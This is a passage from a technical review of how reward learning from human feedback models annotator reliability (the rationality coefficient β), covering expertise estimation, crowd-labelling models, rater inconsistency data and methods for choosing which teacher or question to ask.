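The Boltzmann formula already allows for hard questions, because it predicts more mistakes when the reward gap is small. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that people answer correctly 67.5% of the time when β times the typical spread of the reward gaps is 1, and 84.3% of the time when it is about 3.2. A company could get this improvement by using annotators whose β is about 3.2 times as high, or by showing its current annotators responses whose rewards differ about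 3.2 times as much.

However, a single β per person rules out any change in people's relative reliability from one question to the next.

### One level of expertise per person

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats expertise as a trait of the person. In its simulations, a person steers a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The learner infers a single expertise level for the person, equivalent to β, and how much the person cares about each rule. To fix the scale of the rewards, the learner considers only reward weights that add up to 1.

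In 300 simulated cases with 20 demonstrations each, joint estimation recovered both expertise and preferences better than learners that assumed a wrong value for one of them, with errors about a hundred times smaller on average. The comparison favors joint estimation because the other learners were deliberately given wrong values, while the true values in these cases were always among the few options the joint learner considered. Joint estimation did worse in tests where the true values were not among those options.

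Experts were easier to assess than novices. After 20 demonstrations, the learner could tell that a novice's β was low, but not whether it was 0.1 or 0.2. Estimates improved with up to 40 demonstrations. Each simulated person's β was constant, so the experiment can't show whether a real person's is. Someone who steers well on an open road may be clumsy near obstacles, and a single β would average the two.

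### Separating skill from difficulty

In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues let reliability depend on both the person and the question. Their model, GLAD, is for workers who sort images into two categories. It gives each worker a skill and each image an ease:

P(worker labels the image correctly) = σ(skill × ease).

A worker with a skill of 0 guesses, and one with a negative skill tends to choose the wrong label. Everyone guesses on an image with an ease of 0. GLAD's formula is the scaled-reward formula with ease in place of the reward gap. Eases don't have to be consistent with each other as reward gaps do, so an image can be hard just because it is blurred. GLAD estimates the labels, skills and eases together by expectation–maximisation.

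In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly, but on the hard ones good workers were right 95% of the time and bad workers 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad workers as 25 to 1, but with that many good workers a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reported errors make sense if the ratio was 1 to 25.

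Dawid and Skene's model did worse because of the easy images. It uses only each worker's overall accuracy, which is 77% for bad workers and 97.5% for good ones, so one good worker's vote counts as much as three bad workers' votes. On the hard images, where the weights matter, it should count as much as 18.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photos showed enjoyment or were only social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photos, and majority-vote labels matched on 71.9%, a difference of ten photos. A model of worker skill alone might have done as well, so this result does not show that modelling difficulty helped. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018) used GLAD in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* and argued that estimating skill well matters more for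 recovering the labels than estimating difficulty.

GLAD still treats skill as a stable trait. It assumes that a more skilled worker is more likely to be right on every image, so it cannot represent a nurse and a lawyer who are each better in their own field.

### Teachers with different areas of competence

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace each teacher's coefficient with a β-function, which gives a β for every pair of trajectories the teacher might compare:

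P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) · (r(A) − r(B))).

In their experiments, β has a peak of 1 at the centre of the teacher's area of competence and falls off around it in a bell shape:

β(A, B) = exp(−‖b · ([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²).

Here g gives the features of each trajectory that expertise depends on, c is the centre of the teacher's area of expertise, and b determines how narrow that area is. For example, suppose expertise about a walking robot depends on its speed, measured from 0 to 1. One teacher's area is centred at speed 0.25 and another's at 0.75, and b is 3.

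| Comparison | β of the slow-walk teacher | β of the fast-walk teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Two walks at 0.25 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two walks at 0.75 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One walk at each speed | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Neither teacher is much use for comparing two walks at different speeds, but the robot needs these comparisons to learn whether it should walk quickly or slowly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call them inter-domain queries.

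They simulated four teachers with evenly spaced areas of competence. The teachers were about equally reliable overall, so one coefficient per teacher would have helped little. The learner was PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for training simulated robots on human comparisons. It normally selects pairs on which several copies of its reward model disagree. The researchers also tried selecting similar pairs, to avoid inter-domain queries, and combining the two rules. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs.

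| Teacher | Pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the pair | Models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β for the pair | Similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β for the pair | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The walking score more than tripled when the most competent teacher was the one asked. The gain in pole balancing is less certain, at 1.7 standard errors. Asking only about similar pairs seems to have hurt pole balancing, possibly because such pairs are often uninformative.

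Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the learner the β-functions, so it did not have to discover who was good at what. The scores therefore show how much a learner could gain from knowing these functions. The researchers left estimating the functions to future work, and reported that their first attempts suggested it would be challenging.

Czempin and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method uses a fixed set of comparisons to learn both a reward model and a coefficient βᵢ(s) for each annotator i, which can vary with the situation s. It keeps every coefficient at or above zero, so it can ignore an annotator on some topics but never reverses their answers. It also uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so it still needs some known answers.

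According to Hosseini and colleagues, reliability-aware preference learning (2025) estimates the reliability of each judgment instead of each annotator. The reward model then learns more from the judgments that seem reliable. This makes sense if some questions are too hard for most annotators. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* points out that reward models often favour long answers, and answers that agree with the user, over factually correct ones. It attributes this largely to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and biases. If nobody has time to check the facts in a long answer, everyone's β is low on that question, so reweighting annotators won't help.

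### How consistently people rate chatbots and harm

All these β-functions and skills came from models or simulations. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for stable reliability in two datasets of real ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

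The researchers first looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM, and found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a plain factual answer. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases don't show how often such large contradictions occur.

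PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often this happens. It contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

To compare people with topics, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for PluriHarms:

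1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated the variance of the person's ratings within the theme.
3. They divided this by the average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that person's ratings.

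For example, if someone's ratings in a theme are 20, 50, 60, 80 and 90, their variance is 750. If random sets of five of their ratings have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts.

The researchers then modelled the ratios of 97 people, using their age, sex, education, income, politics and other characteristics. None of these had more than a small effect, so a company could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators. The remaining variance between themes was 0.036, more than four times the 0.008 between people, and a further 0.026 was unexplained. The ratios also formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators.

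The differences between themes are hard to interpret because the prompts within a theme are not equally harmful. A careful person should give a mild question about self-harm a much lower rating than a request for instructions. That gap raises the theme's ratio even though the person is consistent. Some of the differences between themes probably reflect how much their prompts vary in harmfulness.

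### What removing the inconsistent annotators changed

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues present this difference as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed with panels from only the consistent half and 11 with panels from only the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to count both sets of changes. Removing the inconsistent half alone would then have changed about 11% of the verdicts,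 which is still a lot for a safety dataset.

Nobody knows whether the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is not ordinary noise, because inconsistent people were systematically more permissive. But strictness could lower the ratio, because someone who rates nearly everything in a severe theme close to 100 has little variance there, even if they read the prompts carelessly. Permissive annotators may also simply have different values. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

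### How people can differ reliably and still be unpredictable

Methods that estimate one reliability per annotator often find large differences. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested simulated annotators on four datasets, and their expertise estimates were between 0.81 and 0.99 for annotators who were right 90% of the time and at most 0.26 for those who were right 10% of the time. But these annotators had a fixed accuracy by design. Cao and colleagues also infer one reliability per annotator, and their model would do so even if a real annotator's reliability was not stable.

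Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that can be predicted in advance. Their figures support the claim about prediction better than the claim about stability, because a person can be reliably careless without carelessness being related to age or politics. After differences between themes are removed, the variances imply a correlation of 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.026) ≈ 0.24 between a person's ratios in two themes. This is weak, but each person has ratios for about 23 themes, and the average over half of them would have a correlation of about 0.78 with the average over the other half. This second estimate is probably somewhat too high, since a prompt can belong to several themes.

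Both findings can therefore be true. Some people are consistently more reliable than others when averaged over many questions, and a single β measures this average. But the average poorly predicts how reliable someone will be on a particular topic.

The inconsistency ratio also understates how much people differ in noise, because it divides by the person's overall variance, which noise also raises. Suppose someone's considered ratings have a variance of 700 within a theme and 1,000 across all prompts, for a ratio of 0.70. Random errors with a variance of 1,000 would make the person far less reliable but raise the ratio only to 1,700 / 2,000 = 0.85.

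Everyone shares the variation between themes, so it resembles difficulty in GLAD more than it resembles the specialised teachers in *The Expertise Problem*. Specialisation would appear in the unexplained variance, where it is mixed with chance. The data are therefore stronger evidence that some themes are hard for everyone than that different people are good at different themes.

### What a finer coefficient costs

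The benefit of separate coefficients depends on how much a person's reliability varies. Suppose someone gives 100 answers on each of two topics, with the same small reward gap in both. The earlier formula for pooled information gives the following results.

| β on the two topics | One coefficient | Two correct coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 0.7 | 200 | 218 |
| 2 and 0.1 | 220 | 401 |

A single coefficient loses only 8% of the information in the first case but 45% in the second. Most of that 45% is easy to avoid losing, since discarding the person's answers on the weak topic would leave 400 units. A designer who knows roughly what each person is bad at doesn't need a precise β for every question.

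Finding out how each person's reliability varies by theme takes much more data than estimating one coefficient per person. With 100 annotators and 36 themes, there are 3,600 coefficients to estimate instead of 100. Suppose a person's true β is about 1 and typically varies by 0.3 between themes, and the learner already knows that every reward gap is 1. It then takes about 57 answers in a theme before the estimate from those answers should get as much weight as the person's overall average. Covering every person and theme would take about 205,000 answers, compared with 5,700 if each person gave only 57 in total.

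GLAD needs fewer parameters, but it needs several people to label the same item. With only one label per comparison, the learner can't distinguish a hard question from a careless answer. The smile experiment used 3,572 labels for 160 photos, or about 22 per photo. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, with 24 workers and 750 tasks, they needed about 5,500 labels to recover the correct answer to nearly every task when they assigned workers at random.

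Some designers treat reliability as depending on both the person and the question's topic. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a method that estimates each annotator's expertise on each topic, and another that avoids estimation by using annotators' salaries as a rough proxy for expertise. A designer can also shrink each person's estimate for a topic toward that person's overall average.

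More data will not always separate a topic's difficulty from its importance. If everyone's β is half as large on questions about privacy, their answers look the same as if privacy mattered half as much to them. When all the comparisons are within topics, the learner can't tell these cases apart and may give privacy too little weight against other goals. Comparisons between topics could reveal the difference, but in *The Expertise Problem* every teacher answers those badly.

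Asking people the same question twice is a cheaper way to detect the worst problems. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Someone who gives their preferred answer 90% of the time will agree with themselves on 82% of repeated comparisons, and someone who guesses will agree on 50%. Twenty repeats are usually enough to tell the two apart, but not to estimate a separate β for each topic. The check doesn't penalize people with unusual values, who can be as consistent as anyone else, but it misses people who make the same mistake every time.

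## How rationality estimates change whom and what to ask

Many learners choose their own questions, and they need β̂ to do this as well as to interpret the answers, because a question is only worth asking if the answer is likely to be informative. A wrong β̂ can therefore lead the learner to ask the wrong source and then misread the reply.

### Expected information gain

A learner can measure its uncertainty about the reward by entropy, H. This is 1 bit when two reward functions are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain. The expected information gain of a question x is the average drop in entropy that the learner expects from the answer c:

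gain(x) = H(r) − Σ P(c | x) · H(r | c, x).

In the rug example, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the long way is better or worse by 1. If a person with β = 1 compares the two routes, either answer makes the learner 73% confident in one of the reward functions. That leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. The gain would be 0.72 bits for a person with β = 3, but only 0.002 bits for one with β = 0.1.

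The same quantity equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the reward. The rule therefore avoids trivial questions, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. If a robot asks someone to compare two identical routes, it cannot predict the answer, but knowing the reward would not help, so the expected gain is zero.

An inaccurate β̂ makes this calculation inaccurate. If the learner uses β̂ = 1 for the hurried person, whose true β is 0.1, it calculates an expected gain of 0.16 bits from one answer. The answer actually lowers the log-probability of the true reward function by 0.14 bits on average, so the learner would do better not to ask.

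### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues proposed using expected information gain to choose between types of feedback. In their experiment, demonstrations provided a lot of information at first but soon levelled off, while comparisons were slower but eventually provided more. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because the learner can tailor its comparisons to what the demonstrations have shown.

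Ghosal and colleagues argue against making this a general rule. They calculated the expected gain from the best question of each type, using the same β for every type. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low. This surprised them, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories and a comparison is a choice between only two. The finding doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons first, not whether demonstrations are worth collecting.

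They explain the result with a toy model, simplified here. Suppose a person cares about either red tiles or blue ones, and either likes or dislikes them. There are four possible reward functions, so the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The person chooses one of 40 routes. One is full of red, one avoids red, one is full of blue and one avoids blue. Each of these four is worth 1 to a person with the matching taste, −1 to a person with the opposite taste and 0 to anyone who cares about the other colour. The other 36 routes are worth 0 to everyone.

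A demonstration lets the person take any of the 40 routes, while the comparison is only between the route full of red and the one that avoids it.

| β | Expected gain from a demonstration (bits) | Expected gain from the comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, the demonstrator takes one of the 36 neutral routes 88% of the time, and the learner learns nothing from those choices. The comparison leaves those routes out. At β = 5, the demonstrator takes the matching route 80% of the time, which almost settles the question, but the comparison can never provide more than half a bit of information, because the person may not care about red at all.

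In Ghosal and colleagues' own version, the less informative options have small rewards instead of none, and the better choice switches from comparisons to demonstrations at a β of about 1. Adding these options favours comparisons, while adding colours generally favours demonstrations. With more colours, a comparison is more likely to be about the wrong one. With a single colour, comparisons are better at every β.

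The advantage of comparisons depends on choosing the pairs well. If the learner picked two of the 40 routes at random, both would be neutral 81% of the time. A designer who cannot choose the pairs therefore has less reason to prefer comparisons, even when people are noisy.

### Choosing the question and reading the answer

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether β̂ matters more for choosing questions or for interpreting the answers. For each use, they gave the learner either the true coefficients or a default value, which makes four combinations.

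| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | Default β̂ | Where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing questions |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |

In the first case, the comparisons are nearly perfect and the demonstrations nearly random, but the default does not reflect this difference. A learner that uses the correct coefficients to choose its feedback selects comparisons. Interpreting them with β̂ = 1 instead of 10 then does little harm, because it only makes the learner's inferences too cautious.

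In the second case, demonstrations are the most rational type of feedback, and the learner mostly asks for them even with the default, so choosing correctly changes little. But with a β̂ of 10, the learner treats mistakes as very unlikely, so it draws strong conclusions from every one.

They also tried a case where the default β was again too high for every type of feedback, but comparisons were the most rational type. Using the correct β to choose the type of feedback was then very important, and using a wrong β to interpret the feedback did more harm than in the first case. In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, fitting β̂ also helped most when the learner could choose the type of feedback.

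The ratios between coefficients are enough to rank rewards, but not always to choose which type of feedback to request. In the toy model, multiplying every β by five changes the best question from a comparison to a demonstration. A learner that fixes the size of the reward in advance, as Ghosal and colleagues' does, can therefore select the wrong type of feedback even when the ratios are exactly right.

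### Why a less rational person can be more informative

The same calculation can choose between people. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied a learner that knows every teacher's β and asks one teacher at a time. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws two items at random for a teacher to compare.
2. For each teacher, it predicts how likely each answer is and what it would believe about the reward after hearing it.
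3. It calculates the average error of those updated beliefs, weighting the possible rewards by how likely it currently thinks they are.
4. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error and updates its beliefs.

They measured error by the squared distance from the true reward and by log loss. With log loss, the rule is the same as maximising expected information gain, except that the question is fixed and the learner chooses who answers it.

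This rule doesn't always select the teacher with the highest β, because a less rational teacher's mistakes help reveal how much better one option is than another, while a perfectly rational teacher's answers reveal only which is better.

The table compares two situations. In one, the gap is either 1 or −1, so either option could be better. In the other, the gap is either 1 or 3, so the first option is better, but by an amount unknown to the learner.

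| β | Expected gain about which option is better (bits) | Expected gain about the size of the gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

Chan and colleagues proved that, in an extreme case, Boltzmann-rational behaviour completely reveals which candidate reward is true, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. Their construction uses choices between two actions and works for any number of candidate rewards. Identifying the true reward this way requires knowing the person's exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited observations.

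Barnett and colleagues mapped which β is most informative when the learner's beliefs follow a bell-shaped distribution. A higher β is always preferable when the learner thinks either option is equally likely to be better, and it also becomes preferable as the learner's uncertainty grows. A lower β is best when the learner is fairly sure which option is better and by how much.

We can check this for a narrow belief, where the expected gain from one answer is roughly proportional to

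β² · p · (1 − p),

and p is the chance that the teacher picks the better option. The β² reflects how strongly a change in the gap affects a more rational teacher's answers, and p(1 − p) shrinks as mistakes become rare. As in calibration, the product is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which makes p about 92%. If the gap is about 1, the ideal teacher has a β of 2.4, and a teacher with β = 10 provides about a hundredth as much information.

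*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses this score to choose teachers and questions together. It proves that the most rational teacher is not necessarily the most informative, and concludes that developers should not rely only on lawyers and judges to compare answers to legal questions. That advice goes further than the theorem. For a narrow belief, less rational teachers are more informative only if the best teacher is right more than 92% of the time. In the three language-model projects that Freedman and colleagues cite, disagreement rates imply an average accuracy of 76% to 87%, so the best available expert would still be the best person to ask on many questions.

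### Choosing between 21 restaurant critics

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suited vegans. The 21 teachers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers repeated the 100-question run 100 times with new rewards.

The rule produced more accurate reward estimates than always asking the most rational teacher, asking one at random, or always asking a teacher with β = 1. It first selected highly rational teachers, whose feedback showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less rational ones to estimate how much each feature mattered.

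However, the test strongly favoured less rational teachers. Feature weights ranged from −10 to 10, and the features, cleanliness and spiciness, ranged from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants typically differed in reward by about 30. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 is right 99.8% of the time. On most questions, every teacher except the one who guessed was almost always right, which is when asking the most rational teacher is wasteful.

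The error measures also include mistakes in the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight does not change which restaurant is best, and a perfectly rational teacher would give the same answers either way. Some of the rule's advantage may therefore have come from learning this overall size, which would not improve the recommendations.

### Deciding when an answer is worth its cost

Freedman and colleagues consider a learner that has to act while it learns. They call the problem a hidden utility bandit, after the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. At each step, the learner can pull an arm or question a teacher. Pulling an arm produces an item whose utility (its reward) the learner receives but cannot see. A teacher who is questioned compares two random items, at a cost that depends on the teacher. All teachers share the same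 utilities, and the learner tries to maximise total utility minus costs, with later steps counting for less.

Active Teacher Selection keeps a probability for each possible set of utilities and for how often each arm produces each item. Before every step, it simulates many possible futures from these probabilities and picks the action with the best average result. To estimate a future's value, it assumes it will eventually settle on whichever arm then looks best. An answer therefore counts as useful only if it could lead to better actions later, whereas Barnett and colleagues' rule counts any reduction in error as useful.

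The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. ICLR offers 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average value of 6.6, and ICML offers 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the ranking of paper types would be the same, but ICML would be better, with an average of 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0. The system therefore has to learn how much more one type is worth than another, as well as how the types rank.

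The system can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, which is true in principle but of little use here. The professor with β = 0.01 prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap in their value is 3, and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors would take about 40,000 answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps. If β were 1, fewer than 20 answers would be enough.

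The experiment ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each. Asking a question carried no penalty, but it used up a day on which the student could have read a paper. Active Teacher Selection earned more and estimated the utilities more accurately than learners that acted randomly for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then always recommended the conference that looked best. In a separate test with a penalty for each question, as the penalty rose, it asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

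The competing learners learned only from the professor with β = 0.01, who ranks application papers above theory papers just 51.7% of the time. Because of this handicap, their weak results don't show that a fixed schedule is bad. A fairer comparison would have included a learner that asked only the professor with β = 50, but Freedman and colleagues did not test one.

A version of Active Teacher Selection that could decide when to ask, but had the professor picked at random, usually failed to identify the best conference. This shows that the choice of professor matters when two of the three are guessing or nearly guessing, but not that the full method is better than always asking the third.

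### Testing vaccines

The second application treats three COVID-19 tests as teachers and two vaccines, plus no vaccine, as arms. The items are symptoms. Having none is worth 8, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5. The next table compares the tests when the learner wants to know whether a cough is better than a fever and initially thinks both answers are equally likely.

| Test | Price | Chance of a correct answer | Expected gain (bits) | Expected gain per $100 (bits) |
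|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 71% | 0.13 | 11.0 |
| Antigen | $42 | 96% | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| PCR | $62 | 99.8% | 0.98 | 1.6 |

If money is the only constraint, the least reliable test is by far the best value. But every test in the simulation also uses up a step in which the learner could have vaccinated someone. Giving the better vaccine in that step is worth 7.5 on average, while the listed costs of the tests are only 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31. (The paper gives the multiplier for dollar prices as 0.05, but these figures correspond to 0.005.) The lost step therefore matters much more than the tests' prices, which favours the PCR test.

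Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine and used few tests, but it earned slightly less than a learner that never tested anyone and chose arms at random. Random choice earns about 6.1 per step here, so the reward lost while learning must have cancelled out the benefit of finding the better vaccine, at least when later steps count for less. The random learner would never find out which vaccine to recommend after the trial.

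This application also gives no reason to prefer a less rational teacher. The better vaccine leaves more people without symptoms and fewer with a fever, so it is the best choice as long as no symptoms are better than a cough and a cough is better than a fever. The learner therefore needs to know only the order of these three outcomes, which the most reliable test reveals best.

### Always asking the most rational person

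The simple rule of always asking the most rational person has done well against random choice, most clearly on Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated walking robot. Of the methods above, only Barnett and colleagues' has beaten this rule in a direct test, and the teachers in that test were nearly infallible. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with the rule.

It also requires less knowledge, because the learner needs to know only who has the highest β. To infer a gap from someone's mistakes, the learner has to divide the log-odds of their choices by an accurate β̂, and the mistakes must follow the Boltzmann formula. If someone clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, their log-odds never exceed 2.9, and a learner that assumes β̂ = 3 will never estimate a gap much above 1, however large the true gap is.

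When the size of a gap matters, changing the question may be easier than finding someone else to ask. The conference system does poorly because it can only ask professors to compare types of paper. If it could ask the professor with β = 50 to compare a typical selection from ICLR with one from ICML, a single answer would be enough to decide which conference to recommend.

Liu and colleagues found mixed results on whether choosing good questions or good teachers matters more. In a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, the average distance from the true reward was 3.30 with random choices, 2.16 when the learner chose only the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the questions, and 1.25 when it chose both. On the PRISM chatbot ratings, choosing only the teachers worked better than choosing only the questions. Choosing both raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.5 to 1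 point out of 100 compared with random choices.

Liu and colleagues first estimated the β values for PRISM by fixing β at 1 for every group of annotators on one of the 22 topics. This assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic, which could distort comparisons between groups on the other topics. The method may tolerate some error, because in simulations where the true β values were between 0 and 2, adding random amounts of up to 3 to the values used for choosing did little harm. But those simulations did not cover cases where the learner also misreads the answers.

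If a learner always asks the person it trusts most while it is still estimating reliability, it stops collecting evidence about everyone else, and someone who made a few early mistakes may never regain its trust. Freedman and colleagues note that their method could treat each teacher's β as unknown and ask questions partly to learn about the teachers, but this would make the planning problem harder. A simpler option is to send a small share of questions to several people at once, which also provides the shared questions that joint estimation relies on.
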